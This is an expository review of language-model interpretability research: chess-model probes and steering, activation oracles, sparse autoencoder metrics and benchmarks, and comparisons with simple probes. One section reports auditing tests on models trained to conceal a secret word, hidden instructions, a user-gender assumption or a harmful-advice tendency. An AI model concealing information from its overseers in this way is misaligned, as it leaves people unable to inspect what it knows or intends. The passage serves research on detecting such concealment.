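Karvonen had been reading directions from models' activations and adding directions to them before he wrote about SAEs. His January 2024 post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* describes small language models he trained on written records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". He trained them only to predict the next character and never gave them the rules or the positions of the pieces.

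He then trained linear probes to predict from a 512-number activation which piece, if any, stood on each square. On his best model, they classified 99.2% of squares correctly over 10,000 games. Probes on an untrained network reached about 71%, presumably because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece and are therefore easy to guess. Karvonen's later paper on this work, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), reports 99.6% for the trained network and about 75% for the untrained one.

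The choice of labels made a large difference. A probe trained to detect white and black pieces at every move reached only 86%. Training on one player's turns at a time gave the better result, which matches how the model seems to organise the board, as "my" pieces and "their" pieces.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so in March Karvonen tested whether the model used this information by editing it. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. He left the written record of the game unchanged. If the edit worked, the model would choose moves that were legal on a board without the pawn. Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% of its moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit was crude and also made the model's other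 pawns less distinct to the probes.

His second experiment changed how well the model played. When games began with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen suspected that the model was imitating bad players, since good ones rarely reach such positions. A probe for player skill classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Adding a "skill vector" raised the win rate to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, it raised the rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

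Karvonen made skill vectors both from the probe and by subtracting the average activation in 2,000 low-skill games from the average in 2,000 high-skill games. His best result with the probe was 42.2%, so the 43.2% seems to come from the averages. Anthropic later used this simple subtraction method as its comparison, but with one or two examples instead of thousands.

Like the chess posts, the SAE tutorial multiplies an activation by a vector to read a concept and adds a vector to write one. To get a vector from a probe, someone must first choose the concept and label examples of it. This is easy in chess because a program can replay each game and list the pieces, but nobody has such labels for everything GPT-3 might represent. An SAE finds its vectors first and people name them afterwards, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues expected this to be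 the main value of SAE features for steering.

Karvonen could check his probes against the real board, but he has nothing comparable for checking an SAE feature such as feature 317. He ends the March post by naming SAEs among "exciting new innovations", and his later research used SAEs trained on board-game models, where features can be checked against the board.

### Asking a model about activations

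In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and nine colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The method doesn't need labels for each new concept or a list of named features.

The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. For each placeholder, the researchers take one activation from the model under study, rescale it to the length of the oracle's residual stream vector at that position after the second layer, and add it to that vector. This is the same operation as steering, with an activation in place of a decoder vector. The roughly one million training examples cover three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying text, and predicting the words before or after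 the text that produced the activations.

The main tests used models that hide information. One set of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, which is far from reliable but better than the 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%. The third test was to identify which gender a model had learned to assume its user was, and the oracle beat the best earlier internal method, which used SAEs. The fourth was to identify what kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give, and the oracle roughly tied with an existing method. On three of the four tests, the oracle matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model.

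Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, apply a similar technique to naming SAE features. They insert a decoder vector into a language model, which writes a description without seeing any top examples. Their best version was built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and its descriptions agreed with existing labels on 56.1% of features in a strictly filtered sample from across the SAE. Those labels came from top examples, so where the two disagree, either could be wrong.

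Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle gives an answer without showing how the model works, often guesses wrong, and is not trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Karvonen co-wrote, discusses further complaints by other researchers. Oracles invent details, and some of their answers are too vague to be wrong. They can also succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that, in which case a user could have given the text to an ordinary model instead.

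Better training questions, activations from several layers and a stronger injection raised the overall score on the follow-up's new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. Their oracles still hallucinate frequently. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On a version of the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer that met the threshold.

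## Judging whether a sparse autoencoder is any good

Researchers could check the oracles' guesses because they had chosen the secret words themselves, but they have no known correct answers for an SAE trained on ordinary text. Karvonen calls this a major limitation of the field, and his discussion of it is the most critical passage in the post.

Karvonen explains that researchers want to understand how the model works but can't measure that directly, so they look at a sample of features and judge whether each one makes sense. Those judgements are subjective, so papers usually compare SAEs by two proxies, L0 and loss recovered. Loss recovered is the share of the model's predictive performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Training uses neither number and relies on two other proxies, reconstruction error and the L1 penalty. Training on loss recovered would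 take a lot of computation, because calculating it means running the rest of the language model.

An SAE can score better on any of these measures without improving the property it is meant to track. For example, shrinkage lowers the L1 penalty without changing L0. Karvonen also warns that some important concepts may be hard for people to interpret, so choosing SAEs for their interpretability would hide those concepts.

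### What loss recovered hides

The post describes loss recovered as the additional loss that the reconstruction causes, but researchers normally report a fraction. The definition that Karvonen and colleagues use in their board-game paper amounts to:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. The loss rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and to 10 when zeros replace it. The SAE recovers (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0) = 97.5% of the loss.

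That score is high partly because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss all the way to 10. Zeroing erases everything the model has computed so far, so most reconstructions look good by comparison. If it had raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would score 93.3%. An increase of 0.2 isn't trivial either, because with losses in natural logarithms, it means the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability. The average also doesn't show which tokens are affected. An SAE that left 49 tokens in 50 untouched and raised the loss on the fiftieth by 10 would score the same 97.5%, even if that token was the one that depended on a rare fact.

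Combining the score with L0 doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen repeats a warning from OpenAI's TopK paper that an infinitely wide SAE could achieve perfect loss recovered with an L0 of 1 and still be "totally uninteresting". Such an SAE would be a lookup table with one feature for every possible activation, and each feature's decoder vector would be that activation. A passage about a Golden Retriever on a beach and a passage about a Golden Retriever in a park would activate two unrelated features, so nobody would learn from the SAE what the passages have in common.

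### Board games as an answer key

Karvonen returned to board games for his first attempt at a better test. He and his colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and as many on an Othello model. In Othello, players capture discs by surrounding them. A set of 768 yes-or-no facts describes what is on each square of a chess board (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), and 128 do the same for Othello.

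Karvonen and colleagues scored the SAEs in two ways, both based on F1, a measure that combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many true cases it catches. A feature that fires on half of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no others, has an F1 of 0.67. *Coverage* is the average F1 score of the best feature for each fact. In *board reconstruction*, several features can contribute. The researchers selected features that were right about some fact at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games, then used them to predict the boards in another 1,000.

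| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly picked up something the models had learned, because they did very badly on models with random weights. But they missed information that linear probes could find in the same activations. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features detect part of a fact, such as a knight on f3 in certain positions, and few match a whole one.

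The usual metrics, L0 and loss recovered, also failed to reflect a real improvement. SAEs with 8,192 features did no better on them than SAEs with 4,096, but scored higher on both board measures. The usual metrics were still somewhat useful, since the SAEs with the best balance between the two also tended to do best on the board measures. The main weakness of the method is that people chose the list of facts. A feature for a strategic idea missing from the list adds nothing to the score, and natural language has no comparable list.

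### SAEBench

For language models, Karvonen helped to build a broader set of tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs using seven designs and scored them on eight metrics:

- **Loss recovered**, as above.
- **Automated interpretation**, the score for a language model's descriptions of features.
- **Sparse probing**, which tests whether one or a few features can identify a concept such as sentiment.
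- **Absorption**, measured on features for a word's first letter.
- **RAVEL**, which tests whether editing features can change one fact and leave related ones alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
- **Unlearning**, which tests whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject without harming others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)**, which starts with a classifier that has confused two things, such as profession and gender, and switches off the features most associated with the unwanted one.
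- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)**, which switches off the features for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

The main comparison used SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. The plain ReLU design that the post teaches scored worse than other designs on five metrics: loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It did best on sparse probing with a single feature, but only with an L0 above 200, more than twice the limit Karvonen gives.

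Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably mean better results on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, yet they led on five metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Increasing the number of features from 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretation, but it worsened absorption and, for most designs, SCR. A researcher who judged SAEs only by the two numbers in the post would have chosen larger ones and rejected the Matryoshka design.

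An early SAEBench result shows how a metric can mislead. ReLU SAEs at first seemed to suffer less from absorption than other designs, but Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page explains that they suffered the most once the team improved how it trained them. The team believes the original SAEs looked good because so many of their features were dead.

### An audit of the benchmark

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, later tested the reliability of six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), using up to three tests for each. One test repeated an evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any change in the score was noise. Another checked whether better SAEs scored higher on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which make an SAE's quality measurable. The last followed SAEs through training to see whether scores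 rose and whether they could be used to distinguish one SAE from another.

Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the artificial data, TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the known features. A perfect SAE, built from those known features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

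The noise varied widely between metrics. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and the last column gives how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable.

| Metric | Mean score | Spread | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
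| Sparse probing, 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

On the TPP setting shown, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the whole score to be told apart. The most reliable metric in the audit was the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which SAEBench added after publication.

A measurement with low noise can still fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and found that only seven of 34 measurements distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the variant that scored best changed with the random seed used in training. Most papers that propose a new SAE compare small variations of this kind, so some of their reported gains are probably luck.

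Excluding SCR and TPP weakens the case against the plain ReLU design, but the design still lost on three of six metrics. Its only win was on sparse probing with five datasets, where the scores are close, so that may be noise too. Chanin's audit used SAEs trained on only one language model, and it couldn't check automated interpretation or RAVEL against known answers because both need real language.

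### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Karvonen is hopeful at the end of the post because SAEs find features that people can interpret, even though they only look for patterns in activations. He thinks this suggests that SAEs "are uncovering something meaningful" and is evidence that language models learn more than surface statistics.

If that were right, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should have few interpretable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored 100 features from each SAE by automated interpretation. In many settings, the scores were close to those for the trained models, though the gap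 was wider for small models than for large ones.

A likely reason is that text has structure before any model processes it. The word "dog" enters a random network as the same list of numbers every time, and the network produces fairly consistent activations for it, so an SAE can find an easily labeled feature for "dog". When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers each time it appeared, which removed this consistency, the scores fell to about chance.

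This refutes the second half of Karvonen's argument as he states it. Interpretable features alone aren't evidence that a model has learned something, since a model with random weights has them too. The features may still be meaningful in that they reflect real patterns in the text. One of Heap and colleagues' own measurements also suggests that SAEs do find something extra in trained models, and they don't claim otherwise. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

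Better evidence was available when Karvonen wrote. Anthropic's bridge feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, which would not be expected of a network that only preserved the identity of each token. Clamping the feature also changed what the model wrote. The board-game results support the same conclusion, though Heap and colleagues caution that games differ from language, where rare words and useful concepts tend to coincide.

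In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values in one version, froze the encoder vectors in another, and let the decoder vectors move only a limited distance in a third. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs.

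The third version is less random than it sounds. Its decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a vector can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two random vectors with that many dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE had plenty of room to learn. Even so, scores this close are a bad sign for the metrics, because a metric that barely separates a heavily restricted SAE from a normal one is unlikely to show which of two normal ones is better.

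### Comparisons with simpler methods

Practical tasks avoid some of these problems because researchers can measure whether a method does the job better than the alternatives. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification datasets and trained probes either on SAE features or directly on the activations. They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, and tested them with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples that differed from the training examples. SAE probes had no consistent advantage under any of these conditions. With ordinary data, they beat the simpler methods on only 2.2% of datasets.

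A feature for "living room" separated English sentences with and without the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The SAEs' share of wins also depended heavily on the simpler probes they were compared with. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token in a text and the simpler probes only the last one, that share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% against a better simple probe that also used every token.

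Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got similar results in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't seen in training. Probes on single SAE features did much worse, and probes on about 20 features fitted the training data but were less accurate on new kinds of request. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority, citing its own results and other failures, including the poor steering scores on AxBench.

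SAEs did help the same team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for telling harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar faults in their own datasets, but could then find them with simple probes too.

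### Sieve and other favourable cases

Karvonen's own counterexample is "Sieve", a late-2024 case study he wrote with Dhruv Pai and two others. The start-up Benchify was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program varied inputs to find bugs. Benchify wanted tests without regular expressions, a compact notation for matching text, but the model kept using them. Karvonen's team used SAE features to detect when the model was about to write one and steer it away. His CV describes the result as "convincingly beating baseline methods".

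The most useful outside assessment comes from Samuel Marks, who has worked with Karvonen on several papers. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, he called the Benchify work the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found-in-the-wild", if the result holds up. Benchify had apparently already tried better prompts, but the instructions were so long that fixing one fault produced another. Good training examples for a probe were also hard to make, so a method that needs no labels should have an advantage.

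Marks also had doubts. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the authors had been unlucky with their probe data, and guessed that larger models would follow the instructions without steering. Commenters asked why Benchify couldn't just detect regular expressions in the output and regenerate that part. The company did not put the system into production because it was focusing on other parts of its product. Smith and colleagues regard successes like this as somewhat niche, partly because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE should capture easily. Sieve therefore shows that SAEs can outperform other methods on a real problem, but gives little evidence of how often they will.

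Researchers were still divided in 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs and that SAE steering can outperform simple baselines. In *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, the company Goodfire describes using SAEs to find personal data and similarly complains that probing studies mostly use clean labels and test data much like the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately tested bad labels and unfamiliar data, and SAEs still didn't win, though the complaint is fair in general. Chanin thinks the measurement problem is solvable and wants better benchmarks before researchers put more effort into small design changes.

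Researchers agree more about using SAEs to explore. Smith and colleagues moved to other research but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating strange behaviour and faulty data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents them as a way to analyse large collections of text, where having a language model label every document is expensive. For that purpose, it matters less whether a feature reflects something the model learned or a pattern already in the text, because the researcher wants to understand the text.
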